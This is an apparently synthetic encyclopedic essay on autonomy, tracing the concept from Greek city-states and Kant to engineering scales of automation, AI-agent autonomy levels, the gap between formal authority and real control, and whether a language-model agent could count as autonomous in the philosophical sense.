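# Autonomy in AI systems and its effect on human authority and decision-making

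## What does it mean to call a person or a machine autonomous?

A doctor might write that a patient "made an autonomous decision to refuse the operation", meaning that the decision came from the patient, who understood her situation and weighed it by her own values, and that nobody tricked or pressured her. If a relative had lied to her about the risks, the decision would not have been autonomous, even though she alone signed the form. An engineer who writes that a drone "was autonomous for the last ten minutes of the flight" means only that nobody was steering it. That would be true even if the manufacturer had chosen the drone's destination, its route and every rule it followed.

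Both uses are now common. People speak of patient autonomy and regional autonomy, and also of autonomous vehicles, weapons and software agents. Software agents are programs that use AI models to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders. An example helps to distinguish the two uses. The owner of an office block who wants to keep it comfortable can install a thermostat and set it to 21 degrees, hire a building manager, or run a software agent with access to the heating controls, the weather forecast, the meeting calendar and the company's account with its suppliers.

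### From Greek cities to persons

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law", and ancient writers used it to describe cities that governed themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* finds one exception, the orator Dio of Prusa, who seems to have applied it to individuals around the end of the first century. Plato and Aristotle would probably have agreed that a person ruled by reason rules himself, but they did not use this word for it. Renaissance and early modern writers revived the term for states, and for churches that claimed independence from the Pope.

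Immanuel Kant made autonomy a central term of moral philosophy in the 1780s. He built on Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had described moral freedom as "obedience to the law one has prescribed to oneself". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Kant argued that anyone who chooses for reasons has to think of herself as free. A free will still needs a law to guide it. That law can come only from the will itself and cannot take its content from desire or circumstance, which Kant counted as outside influences. The law must therefore hold for everyone, so an autonomous person acts only on principles that she could will all others to follow. Kant based human dignity on this capacity, which he thought every rational being has in full.

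Philosophers today mostly use "autonomy" in a wider and looser sense than Kant did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Kant's moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which people can exercise in any part of their lives, including choosing a career or a diet. Formosa (2021), in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, describes an expansion from obeying universal law to governing oneself by one's own authentic desires, many of which Kant would have treated as alien to the will. Unlike Kant's moral autonomy, personal autonomy also comes in degrees. The political sense of the word remains in use too. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Limits of Autonomy*, defines autonomy in international relations as the extent to which a nation controls what happens within its own borders, and adds that no nation has complete control.

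### Personal autonomy and its two dimensions

Personal autonomy is a person's capacity to decide and act on values and reasons that are their own. In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI systems?*, Prunkl splits it into two requirements. The first is authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs and values are their own and not the product of manipulation. The second is the external dimension, which means that the person has real options and the power to carry out their choices. Prunkl calls the second requirement "agency", a word that most writers on AI reserve for the capacity to pursue goals.

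A building manager could lose either her own judgement or the freedom to act on it. Suppose a salesman has fed her false figures for years, so that she now sincerely argues for his most expensive boilers. She is free to act, but her preference comes from his false figures. Or suppose her judgement is sound, but the owner has locked every control in the building except one window.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard illustration of the second failure in 1986. In Formosa's retelling, a man is stuck alone in a dark pit, where he can choose whether to eat, sleep or scratch his left ear now or a little later. Nobody deceives him and he makes these choices himself, but on Raz's account he still lacks autonomy because he has no "adequacy of options". The number of choices a person makes is therefore a poor measure of their autonomy.

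Some philosophers would say that the man in the pit is unfree but may be perfectly autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy generally reserves "freedom" for the ability to act without constraint and with sufficient resources, and "autonomy" for the independence of the desires that move a person to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same split among theorists and suggests a compromise, under which autonomy is present in both cases but more robust where outside conditions support it. Both dimensions matter for the study of technology because a machine can limit a person's options or influence her values, and can do either without the other.

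Theories also differ over what makes a value someone's own. In procedural theories, this depends only on how the person came to endorse the value. In Harry Frankfurt's well-known version, a person acts autonomously when she acts on a desire that she wants to have. Substantive theories also set conditions on the value's content, because someone raised to think herself inferior may sincerely endorse her own subordination. In relational theories, social relations form and sustain autonomy, so depending on other people is not a failure of autonomy.

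Calling a person autonomous also implies something about how others should treat her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an ideal of autonomy, which perhaps nobody reaches, from basic autonomy, the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself. Most adults have basic autonomy, and this is a reason not to override their choices for their own good. Formosa points out that we have no comparable duty to respect machines and seek their consent, at least for now.

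### Machine autonomy

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a system carries out a task without human direction or intervention while it runs. A thermostat has a little, because once the owner sets it to 21 degrees, it measures the room's temperature and switches the boiler on or off without anyone watching. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) contrast a self-driving car, which has some machine autonomy because it navigates by itself, with a remote-controlled car, which lacks it because it moves only when somebody works the controls.

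Recent definitions share this core but differ in detail. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven accounts of AI agents from computer science and define autonomy as the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as "self-action" and places an agent that pauses for approval at frequent checkpoints at the low end. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Autonomy in this sense is as much a design choice as an ability, since the same program can run alone or stop for permission at every step. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so a software agent that checks each step with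 a second software agent has low autonomy on their definition, though the two together may have high autonomy if it is measured by how little humans are involved.

How long a machine can run unaided only partly determines its degree of autonomy. Formosa ties that degree to the range of inputs a machine responds to and the range of conditions in which it can act unaided. The thermostat runs for months but responds to one number and controls one switch. The software agent might run for only an afternoon, but in that time it might move a meeting to a cooler room, preheat the third floor and order blinds for the south windows.

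None of these definitions covers where the machine's goals came from. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026), autonomy in engineering originally meant that a system had more flexibility in how it reached its goals, while people outside the system still set the goals and rules. The software agent fits that description because it works out that blinds would help, but the owner decided that comfort was worth paying for. Prunkl concludes that machine autonomy resembles human autonomy only superficially, if at all. Formosa sees more overlap, because both people and machines become more autonomous as they make more of the significant choices in more contexts. The two views are compatible if the similarity is limited to the range of choices and doesn't extend to authenticity, which is not part of what the engineer's sentence about the drone means.

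*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which an agent is autonomous only when nobody retains authority over what it does. A self-driving car is then "delegated" rather than autonomous, as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. This is closer to the Greek meaning, since a city under a governor's orders was not autonomous even if the governor rarely sent any. But the definition would also exclude most products now called autonomous, which is a reason to prefer the ordinary definition and treat authority over a machine as a separate question.

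### Agency, intelligence, consciousness and free will

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals, and it can vary independently of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it works through figures in the background all day without supervision. Their second example, an agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback, has more agency and less autonomy. In the office block, the thermostat resembles the calculator agent. The software agent has far more agency, but the owner can still reduce its autonomy to almost nothing by requiring her approval for each action.

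Researchers disagree about what internal states a system needs to count as an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require human-like mental states. Formosa and colleagues have a stricter requirement, that an agent adjust to its surroundings in pursuit of its own aims. They judged that the AI systems of early 2025 fell short because designers had fixed their objectives in advance. A bacterium meets this requirement because it swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances to keep itself alive. It does this without awareness, so basic agency does not require consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) describes richer levels of agency, from setting goals through beliefs and desires, to endorsing those beliefs and desires on reflection, to assessing them rationally. The reflective levels are close to what philosophers require of an autonomous person, but whether each of them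 requires consciousness is a further question.

Intelligence is also distinct from autonomy. A very capable system may do nothing until someone asks it a question, while a crude one may run unattended for years. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, observes that for machines "governance" simply means control, and cites the Watt governor, an unintelligent device that controls the speed of a steam engine. Wheeler distinguishes this milder kind of self-government from a more demanding kind, in which a machine would form and revise its own life-plan and might have to be conscious to do it.

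Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* distinguishes free will, the metaphysical question of whether prior causes determine what people do, from autonomy, a normative concept about acting on reasons that one can call one's own. Doubts about one tend to raise doubts about the other, but someone who believes that every decision has a prior cause can still see a difference in autonomy between a patient whose relative lied to her and a patient who heard the truth.

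### Delegation, authority and the three loop positions

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another while keeping the right to set its terms and take it back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, stress that delegation assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work, and so raises the question of who answers for the result. The amount of authority depends on how much the instruction leaves open. When the owner sets the dial to 21 degrees, she decides what "comfortable" means. If she instead tells the building manager or the software agent to "keep the building comfortable", the manager or agent has to decide whose comfort counts and how much to spend on it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) makes the point that because AI agents interpret vague instructions, users give them considerable authority over how the work proceeds, along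 with the work itself. It also matters whether the owner can undo the outcome. She can turn the heating down again, but a signed contract for a new boiler is harder to reverse.

A person can have formal authority, the right to overrule a decision, without having effective control, the ability to change what happens. Effective control requires time, knowledge and means. An owner who has lost the password to her heating system still has formal authority over the temperature but no effective control of it.

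Economists studied this gap in companies long before anyone had a software agent. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, contrast formal authority with "real authority", by which they mean effective control over decisions. In their model a superior has the right to choose a project and a subordinate looks into the possibilities. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. An informed superior picks her favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed superior does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could turn out much worse. The proposal is worth αB to her on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how well the subordinate's preferred project serves her. Her expected payoff is

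EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of informing herself. The middle term covers the cases in which she rubber-stamps. They occur with probability (1 − E)e, and in each of them she had every right to decide otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that the owner properly studies one question in ten, and the software agent has a well-researched proposal nine times in ten. She then makes a real choice in 10 per cent of cases and approves the agent's choice in 81 per cent. In the other 9 per cent, neither has the information and nothing happens. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real authority towards the subordinate. Their subordinate has private interests, such as a career, that conflict with what the superior wants. With a software agent, α can fall below 1 even without private interests, because a badly specified objective has the same effect.

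Engineers and lawyers usually describe the human role by its position relative to a decision "loop". Formosa defines three positions. With a human in the loop, the machine offers options and waits for a person to choose. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself unless a person steps in. With the human out of the loop, no one can intervene. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) calls the first kind of oversight participatory and the second supervisory.

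These positions apply to individual decisions, so one machine can combine all three. The software agent might ask before it buys anything, give ten minutes' notice before it shuts off the ventilation, and adjust the radiator valves without giving anyone a chance to object. Formosa gives a similar example of a robot that makes tea only when its owner asks, but then chooses its own path around the cat.

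The loop positions also describe formal authority better than effective control. Formosa warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can leave a person formally in the loop while the machine in practice acts with little or no oversight. A person on the loop can also lose effective control if they cannot respond in time. Another of Formosa's robots calls the emergency services when it detects a fall, unless the user cancels within ten seconds. A user can stop a false alarm caused by dropping a heavy bag, but a user who has fainted cannot exercise the same right to cancel.

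## What changed when engineers began to speak of autonomy instead of automation?

Automation means having a machine do a task that people did, usually by a procedure fixed in advance. A dishwasher, for example, fills, heats, sprays and drains in an order that its designers chose, whatever is on the plates. When engineers began to describe some machines as autonomous, they mostly meant machines that select their own steps towards a goal, because nobody could list beforehand all the conditions in which they would have to work. An automatic survey drone flies through a stored list of points, while an autonomous one receives only the boundaries of the area, works out a route, and changes it when it meets a crane that is not on the map.

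In *Normgiving Technology?*, the philosopher Gransche (2024) finds a contrast between automatic and autonomous systems in several engineering definitions. An automatic system chooses among a few alternative processes by rule, so anyone who knows the rules and the sensor readings can predict what it will do. An autonomous system selects among many possible sequences of actions. One US definition for unmanned vehicles adds that human operators or another system assign the vehicle's goals. A 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory instead explained the difference by saying that an autonomous system "has free will". Gransche treats this as a metaphor at best, since the system only applies selection criteria that people gave it.

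### Where the line blurs

In the late 1970s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program for a robot arm that took nuts off bolts. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn, pulled, and measured the force. If the nut resisted, the arm let go, turned back and repeated the steps until the nut came away. The program was automatic because every step followed a fixed rule. But the programmers had not specified how many turns any nut would need, and the arm worked on bolts they had never measured.

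A route planner ranks thousands of routes by a formula, although it seems to choose among them. A system that learns from experience can change its own formula, but Gransche points out that it does so by following rules for learning that people set. The difference between automatic and autonomous is therefore one of degree, and it depends on how much of the machine's behaviour its designers could have written down before it started.

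Engineers never restricted the word "automation" to simple machines. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, *Automation* (2003), defines it as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform, and doesn't specify how the device does it. In a classic paper on the problems that automation causes for operators, Bainbridge (1983) described the aim of automation as replacing human planning and problem solving as well as manual control. Much of what engineers now call autonomy would have fitted that description.

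### Ten levels and four functions

Because the difference is one of degree, engineers built scales for it. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They studied underwater vehicles with cameras and mechanical arms, which a person on the surface controlled with some help from a computer. They set out ten ways of dividing a decision between the two:

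1. The human makes every decision, and the computer only carries out the result.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the human need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it.
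7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if the human asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell the human.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and, if it does, whether to tell the human.

The human is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of it from level 7. Computers at levels 7 and 9 do the same work with the same freedom, and the levels differ only in what the human finds out afterwards. The steps between levels are also unequal in importance. Moving from level 2 to level 3 only adds a suggestion, while moving from level 5 to level 6 means the computer no longer needs a person's approval and acts unless the person objects.

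Sheridan and Verplank called these levels of automation. Later writers often treated them as levels of autonomy. Gransche cites a 2019 book on unmanned vehicles that renames the list the "Sheridan Scale for Autonomy", a change in vocabulary that involved no change in the machines.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) rated four functions separately instead of giving the whole system a single number, because designers can automate each function to a different extent. The four are acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. For example, a software agent that runs the heating in an office block might read every sensor and forecast tomorrow's temperatures without help, propose a new supply contract for the owner to consider, and have no power to sign it. It would score high on the two information functions, in the middle on selection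 and at the bottom on carrying out the action.

Armed forces nevertheless continued to produce single scales of autonomy. Gransche's examples include a US Navy scale with six levels, from "human operated" to "fully autonomous", and an Air Force scale that runs from 0, for a remotely piloted vehicle, to 10, for "fully autonomous". A commander told that a vehicle is at level 6 would need to know which service had rated it.

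### Scales and definitions for AI agents

The scale that Feng and colleagues published in 2025 describes what is left for the user to do. They hold the AI model, its tools and the request constant, and vary only the arrangement between user and agent. The user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator. She plans the research and opens the web pages herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. At level 2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she rewrites it, and they divide the tasks. She can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 she is a consultant. The agent does most of the work and asks for her views. She can comment and request changes, but may not be able to take over the work or edit it directly.

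At level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a password or consent for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 will usually outweigh the benefits. They see a case for it where the agent works in a sealed test environment, or where the material is so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

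The same level name can mean different things on different scales of agent autonomy. Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare four such scales in *Defining AI Agents*, a compendium of definitions and tests. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, "consultant" is the AI's role at level 2, where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, "consultant" is the human's role at level 3, where the AI leads. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation to measure the share of tasks that a system can perform without oversight. The lowest level of the fourth scale, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a system that only makes recommendations, and the other three levels put the human in, on and out of the loop.

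The classifications differ on whether any existing system belongs at the top level. Lassiter and Bent write that no fully autonomous AI agents are yet in operation. Feng and colleagues had already put two research systems at level 5, one that plays the video game Minecraft and one that conducts machine-learning experiments and writes them up. Both statements can be true, because a system can run without a user inside a game and still depend on people for everything outside it.

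The word "agent" is no more settled. Lassiter and Bent contrast OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires a language model to direct its own processes and use of tools and to keep control over how it does the task. A program that backs up a company's files every night fits OpenAI's wording but not Anthropic's, because a programmer fixed every step. Two current definitions of the same product thus differ over the old distinction between automatic and autonomous. Lassiter and Bent propose instead that a system can be more or less of an agent along five dimensions: autonomy, interaction with an environment, learning, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time.

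The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble describes as some degree of independence from human involvement. The Act sets no particular level, so a tool that drafts letters for a clerk to check and an agent that sends them unread can both qualify. A different requirement separates AI from ordinary software: the system must infer from its input how to generate its output. The preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. The Act therefore makes the same distinction as engineers do between following a procedure and working one out, but expresses it with the word "infers" rather than "autonomy".

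### Self-directedness and self-sufficiency

A more basic objection is that any single scale of autonomy combines two properties, which Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, call self-directedness and self-sufficiency. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself, as when an elderly man still lives independently. A machine can have much of one and little of the other, and the two mismatches lead to opposite mistakes.

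Giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify results in over-trust, and giving it less results in under-reliance. Bradshaw and colleagues use NASA's early Mars rovers as an example of under-reliance. The rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers on Earth managed them in detail because a failure would have been so expensive. Even when a machine's freedom matches its abilities, people who work with a capable and independent machine may not understand what it is doing or when it will finish.

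Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that a system can be autonomous only with respect to a particular task and setting. A household thermostat does its one job independently, but it would not work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A member of the US Navy's special forces may seem highly autonomous, but he relies heavily on his team, and the team relies on the rest of the Navy. Bradshaw and colleagues draw on a 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The board had heard several proposals for basing new designs on levels of autonomy, and it recommended dropping the debate over definitions. It reasoned that a mission consists of many functions running at once, and that the division of work between human and computer can differ for each function and change from minute to minute.

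This criticism only partly applies to Feng and colleagues' scale. They separate an agent's autonomy from its capability, which is close to separating self-directedness from self-sufficiency, and their five levels track only autonomy. They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. These would partly tie autonomy to a setting, since each certificate would apply to a particular set of tools and a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed.

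But the test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels combines the two properties again. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it falls short, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer help, and the agent's level is the one at which it first succeeds. Suppose a developer lets a poor agent run unsupervised and it usually fails. Its autonomy is high under Feng and colleagues' definition, because its developer designed it to work without a user, but low under their test, because it needs a user to succeed. This is a plain case of over-trust, the combination a safety inspector would most want to find, yet the test would record the agent as one of the least autonomous.

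### One coding agent on two scales

Suppose customers named O'Brien cannot log in to an online shop because its software mishandles the apostrophe. The shop gives the problem to a coding agent, which reads the code, finds the bug, rewrites three files, runs the tests forty times and submits a fix. A programmer first hears from the agent when it submits the fix, which she must approve before it goes live.

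Two scales rate this agent's autonomy differently. On Feng and colleagues' scale, she is an approver, so the agent is at level 4 of 5, the second highest. They put two real coding agents, Devin and SWE-agent, at the same level, based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. On the OECD scale, as Lassiter and Bent reproduce it, a system that suggests an action and proceeds only if a human approves has "low-action autonomy", the second lowest of four levels.

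The two scales disagree because they measure different things. Feng and colleagues' scale measures the user's involvement over the whole job, and the programmer was absent for nearly all of it. The OECD scale classifies an action by who can authorise or stop it, and the action that matters to the shop's customers is the release. The OECD scale would put the agent at the top if applied to each of the forty test runs instead, because nobody approved those or had a chance to stop them. An engineer estimating how much labour the agent saves would do better with Feng and colleagues' scale, and a manager checking whether faulty code can reach customers unseen would do better with the OECD's.

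Neither scale reflects a change of setting. Suppose the company moves the agent, with the same approval rule, from the shop to a thirty-year-old payroll program that has no tests. The agent stays at level 4 of 5 on one scale and level 2 of 4 on the other. It is as self-directed as before but less self-sufficient. It can no longer check its own work, so the programmer's approval, which was a second check in the shop, is now the only one.

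### Chiodo's twofold shift

In *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, the philosopher Chiodo (2021) describes a shift in vocabulary that she attributes to something other than better machines. People used to define technologies by automation and themselves by autonomy, and now they increasingly do the reverse. She finds this strange because the Greek words behind "automation" suggest chance and acting without thought, while "autonomy" has, since Kant, stood for what is most distinctively human.

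Her explanation also starts from Kant, who held that a person with an autonomous will is free and can therefore be blamed. Kant compared any lesser freedom to that of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up. Nobody blames a turnspit, and Chiodo infers that people who hand their decisions to machines gain a way to escape blame, with the machine as a scapegoat that bears the responsibility for them.

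Chiodo supports this with two experiences of her own. Google displayed the wrong university beside her name, and each time she sent proof of the right one, she received the same automatic refusal. The error disappeared only after she spoke to a person at a former publisher, whose outdated web page had supplied it. She also served for years on a committee at her university that uses an automated system to assess academics' publications. The system was built around scientific and technical articles and wrongly marks some humanities articles as missing from a major index. The committee knows this and still uses it. She grants that the system saves time, but she thinks members also want to be able to blame it if something goes wrong.

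The committee is Chiodo's best evidence, because the account comes from a participant and because saving time does not fully explain why people keep a tool they know to be unfair. But it is evidence about delegation, not vocabulary. Nobody needed to call the publication system or Google's form autonomous, and "the system did it" works just as well as an excuse when the system is merely automated. The human half of the shift has even less support, because Chiodo shows people behaving like relays for a machine's decisions but not describing themselves that way.

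Engineers also had more ordinary motives, including speed and safety. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft because a signal to Earth and back would take too long for controllers to deal with an urgent problem. The undersea research behind the ten levels began when divers were dying in the North Sea, and a remote-controlled arm could work at depths where a diver risked his life. Waymo, which makes driverless cars, cited safety as part of its reason for removing the driver's role, after its tests showed that drivers trusted a partly automated car so much that they didn't watch the road. Chiodo sees an attempt to escape responsibility in that decision too, though she accepts that driverless cars may reduce collisions.

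Cost is a third motive, and the hope of saving money can drive purchases even when the savings don't appear. Salaries are the largest expense in systems that combine people and machines, according to Bradshaw and colleagues, and the US Navy hoped that more capable machines would let it sail large ships with smaller crews. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) call it a myth that automation reduces the need for personnel, partly because operators also have to monitor the machine.

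NASA took back control of its Mars rovers because so much would have been lost if they failed. If people handed control to machines mainly to avoid blame, they should hand over the most where failure would bring the most blame, and NASA did the opposite. The choice of words does not fit this explanation well either. When a car kills someone, people have an obvious reason to want a scapegoat, yet Chiodo herself notes that European official documents on driverless cars tend to prefer "automated" to "autonomous".

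The people closest to the machines have often remained responsible. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Three decades later, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warned against turning active controllers into passive monitors when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. These operators lost control but kept the blame, which is worse for them than the exchange Chiodo describes. Her account fits better for people further away, such as a committee that chooses a system or a company that answers complaints with a form letter.

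Engineers built machines that choose their own steps for reasons of speed, safety and cost, but those reasons don't explain why they called the machines autonomous rather than "unmanned" or "highly automated". Gransche thinks that some people use the word because it serves their interests and others repeat it without reflection. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) describe it as a metaphor among AI researchers and want language that makes visible again the people who act at every stage of a system's design and use. A metaphor can hide those people even if nobody adopted it for that purpose, so Chiodo could be right about an effect of the word but wrong about the motive for using it.

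## Could a machine be autonomous in the sense in which people are?

Personal autonomy requires values and reasons that are a person's own, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value or reason someone's own. Their accounts range from those that rule out any machine to those that would count much existing software as autonomous.

One example can test them all. A school uses a software agent to buy food for its canteen. The agent runs on a large language model, a program that learned to produce language from huge amounts of text. The model's developer then trained it further to be honest, careful and helpful. The head cook has told the agent to keep lunches healthy and below £2.50 a child. The agent reads the menus, compares suppliers, places orders and writes notes for the following week, but none of this changes the model. One week the agent drops the cheapest chicken supplier after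 reading that inspectors caught the firm relabelling old meat. When the cook asks why the chicken now costs more, the agent gives that reason.

### Kant and the turnspit

Kant's comparison with a turnspit, which Chiodo applied to blame, comes from an argument about where an action starts. Some philosophers of his time held that an action is free if its cause lies inside the person, just as people say a clock moves freely because nobody pushes its hands. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant called this a "wretched subterfuge". He thought that a person whose ideas follow from earlier causes no longer in his power is no freer than a turnspit, even though ideas rather than wheels drive his actions.

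The turnspit has machine autonomy because it does its task without human direction while it runs. Kant had therefore considered something close to the engineers' sense of the word and judged that it fell far short of freedom. He thought that human actions have causes too, and wrote that with enough insight into a man's motives one could calculate his conduct as surely as an eclipse and still maintain that he is free. In Kant's view, this freedom belongs to the man considered as a being outside time, whose only laws are those he gives himself through reason. Nobody can observe it, but people have to assume it because they recognise moral duties. A thief who knows that he ought not to have stolen must suppose that he could have refrained.

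This makes Kant's account hard to apply to machines. In his view, being deterministic does not rule out a program's autonomy, since human behaviour, as observed, is just as determined. But nothing a machine did could show that it was autonomous.

In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker assume for the sake of argument that robots will one day match human intelligence across the board. They dismiss the common objection that robots can't be moral agents because they lack emotions, since psychopaths have abnormal emotions and may still be responsible for what they do. They ask whether such a robot would have a will in Kant's sense, the capacity to act on one's own representation of a law. They think it more plausible that robots would follow their rules blindly, as animals follow instinct, and conclude that robots are very unlikely to become moral agents.

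A thermostat follows its rule blindly, but the canteen agent can quote its instructions, ask whether frozen lasagne counts as healthy, and point out that two instructions conflict. Kant, however, required more than the ability to represent a rule. On Benossi and Bernecker's reading, people make the moral law binding on themselves, though they do not invent its content. The canteen agent avoids lying to suppliers because training made lying unlikely, and there is no evidence that the rule binds it in any other way.

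### Desires about desires, and how they arose

Harry Frankfurt's account is easier to apply, because it concerns the structure of a mind. In 1971 he compared two drug addicts. The first hates his addiction and wants the craving to stop moving him. The second, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which it is. Only the first addict has a view about which of his desires should move him, and Frankfurt thought that the capacity to form such a view makes someone a person. The first addict still lacks free will, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by.

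A machine would need ordinary desires before it could have desires about those desires. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), which cites Frankfurt, argues that AI agents are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally understood them, and so seem to lack genuine agency. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It finds that many of the main theories of belief and desire imply that agents built on language models can have both. On one such theory, to want something is just to be disposed to act and think in certain ways. The main exception is a theory on which a desire must work inside a system much as it does in human psychology.

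Experiments can settle part of this question. A language model may answer the same question differently when a user rewords it, which suggests that it has no stable belief behind its answers. But List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites a 2023 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark found that language models learn to represent internally where places are and when events happened, and that these representations stay stable when the wording of a prompt changes.

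Desires about desires are easy to imitate. A programmer could give the canteen agent one number for how much it weighs price, another for how much it ought to weigh price, and a rule that moves the first towards the second. Few people would call the result a person. Frankfurt's critics raised a similar problem about humans. If a desire needs endorsement, so does the desire that endorses it, and it is unclear why the higher desire should count as what the person really wants. A human's higher desire does at least affect much else that he does. The unwilling addict, for example, throws away his supply and asks his friends to keep him from buying more. If the cook asks the canteen agent whether it would rather care less about price, it will answer, but the answer will usually not affect next week's orders or anything else, so it is weak evidence of a desire about a desire. In a later agent,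 such answers might be connected to the rest of its behaviour.

John Christman thinks that the right structure of desires is not enough, because a skilled manipulator could install the higher desire along with the lower one. He therefore considers how a desire developed. In the 1991 version of his account, a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she paid attention to the process, provided that nothing was distorting her reflection. A woman might learn that she became a doctor only because her father hid the letters from the art school. If she would have resisted the development of her ambition had she known this, the ambition was not her own.

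The canteen agent had no earlier version that could have resisted its training. This does not settle whether it is autonomous, because infants cannot resist their upbringing either, and Christman allows a hypothetical judgement about whether one would have resisted. But the developer also trained the abilities the agent would use to make that judgement. If the company rewarded the model for speaking well of its values, the model's approval of them is evidence only of what the company rewarded. A machine could meet Christman's condition if it could examine its training with abilities that the training had not biased towards approval, but there is no established way to check whether a machine has such abilities.

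### Answering to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask whether the process that leads to an action responds to reasons. Their theory draws on a kind of story that Frankfurt invented. In Benossi and Bernecker's version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and has a device that will take over Jones's brain if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones kills Smith of his own accord, and the device never switches on. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet many philosophers hold him responsible.

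Fischer and Ravizza therefore look only at the process that actually produced the act. It must be moderately responsive to reasons, which means that a person acting through it would recognize good reasons to act differently, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and would act on at least some of them. The process must also be the person's own, which requires him to see himself as the source of what he does and to accept that others may fairly praise or blame him for it. Jones could meet both conditions although he had no alternative, so lacking one does not disqualify a deterministic program.

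In *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, Battaglia (2026) finds a theory of autonomy in this theory of responsibility and argues that machines cannot properly meet either condition. She also draws on Stephen Darwall, who holds that moral obligations arise from demands that people have the standing to make on one another, and Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it. She argues that machines, however advanced, turn inputs into outputs but do not take on commitments or recognise anybody as entitled to a justification. She uses this argument to support the view that no machine should have authority over human life and death.

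Battaglia does not examine a particular AI system, and her case is much stronger for responsiveness to reasons than for the other condition. The canteen agent dropped a supplier after learning that the firm had cheated, and it would have gone back if the cook had shown that the news report was about a different firm with a similar name. Fischer and Ravizza define responsiveness by how a process would behave in a range of circumstances, and the agent's behaviour fits their definition. Anyone who denies that the agent responds to reasons has to add a requirement, such as that it must understand them as a person would.

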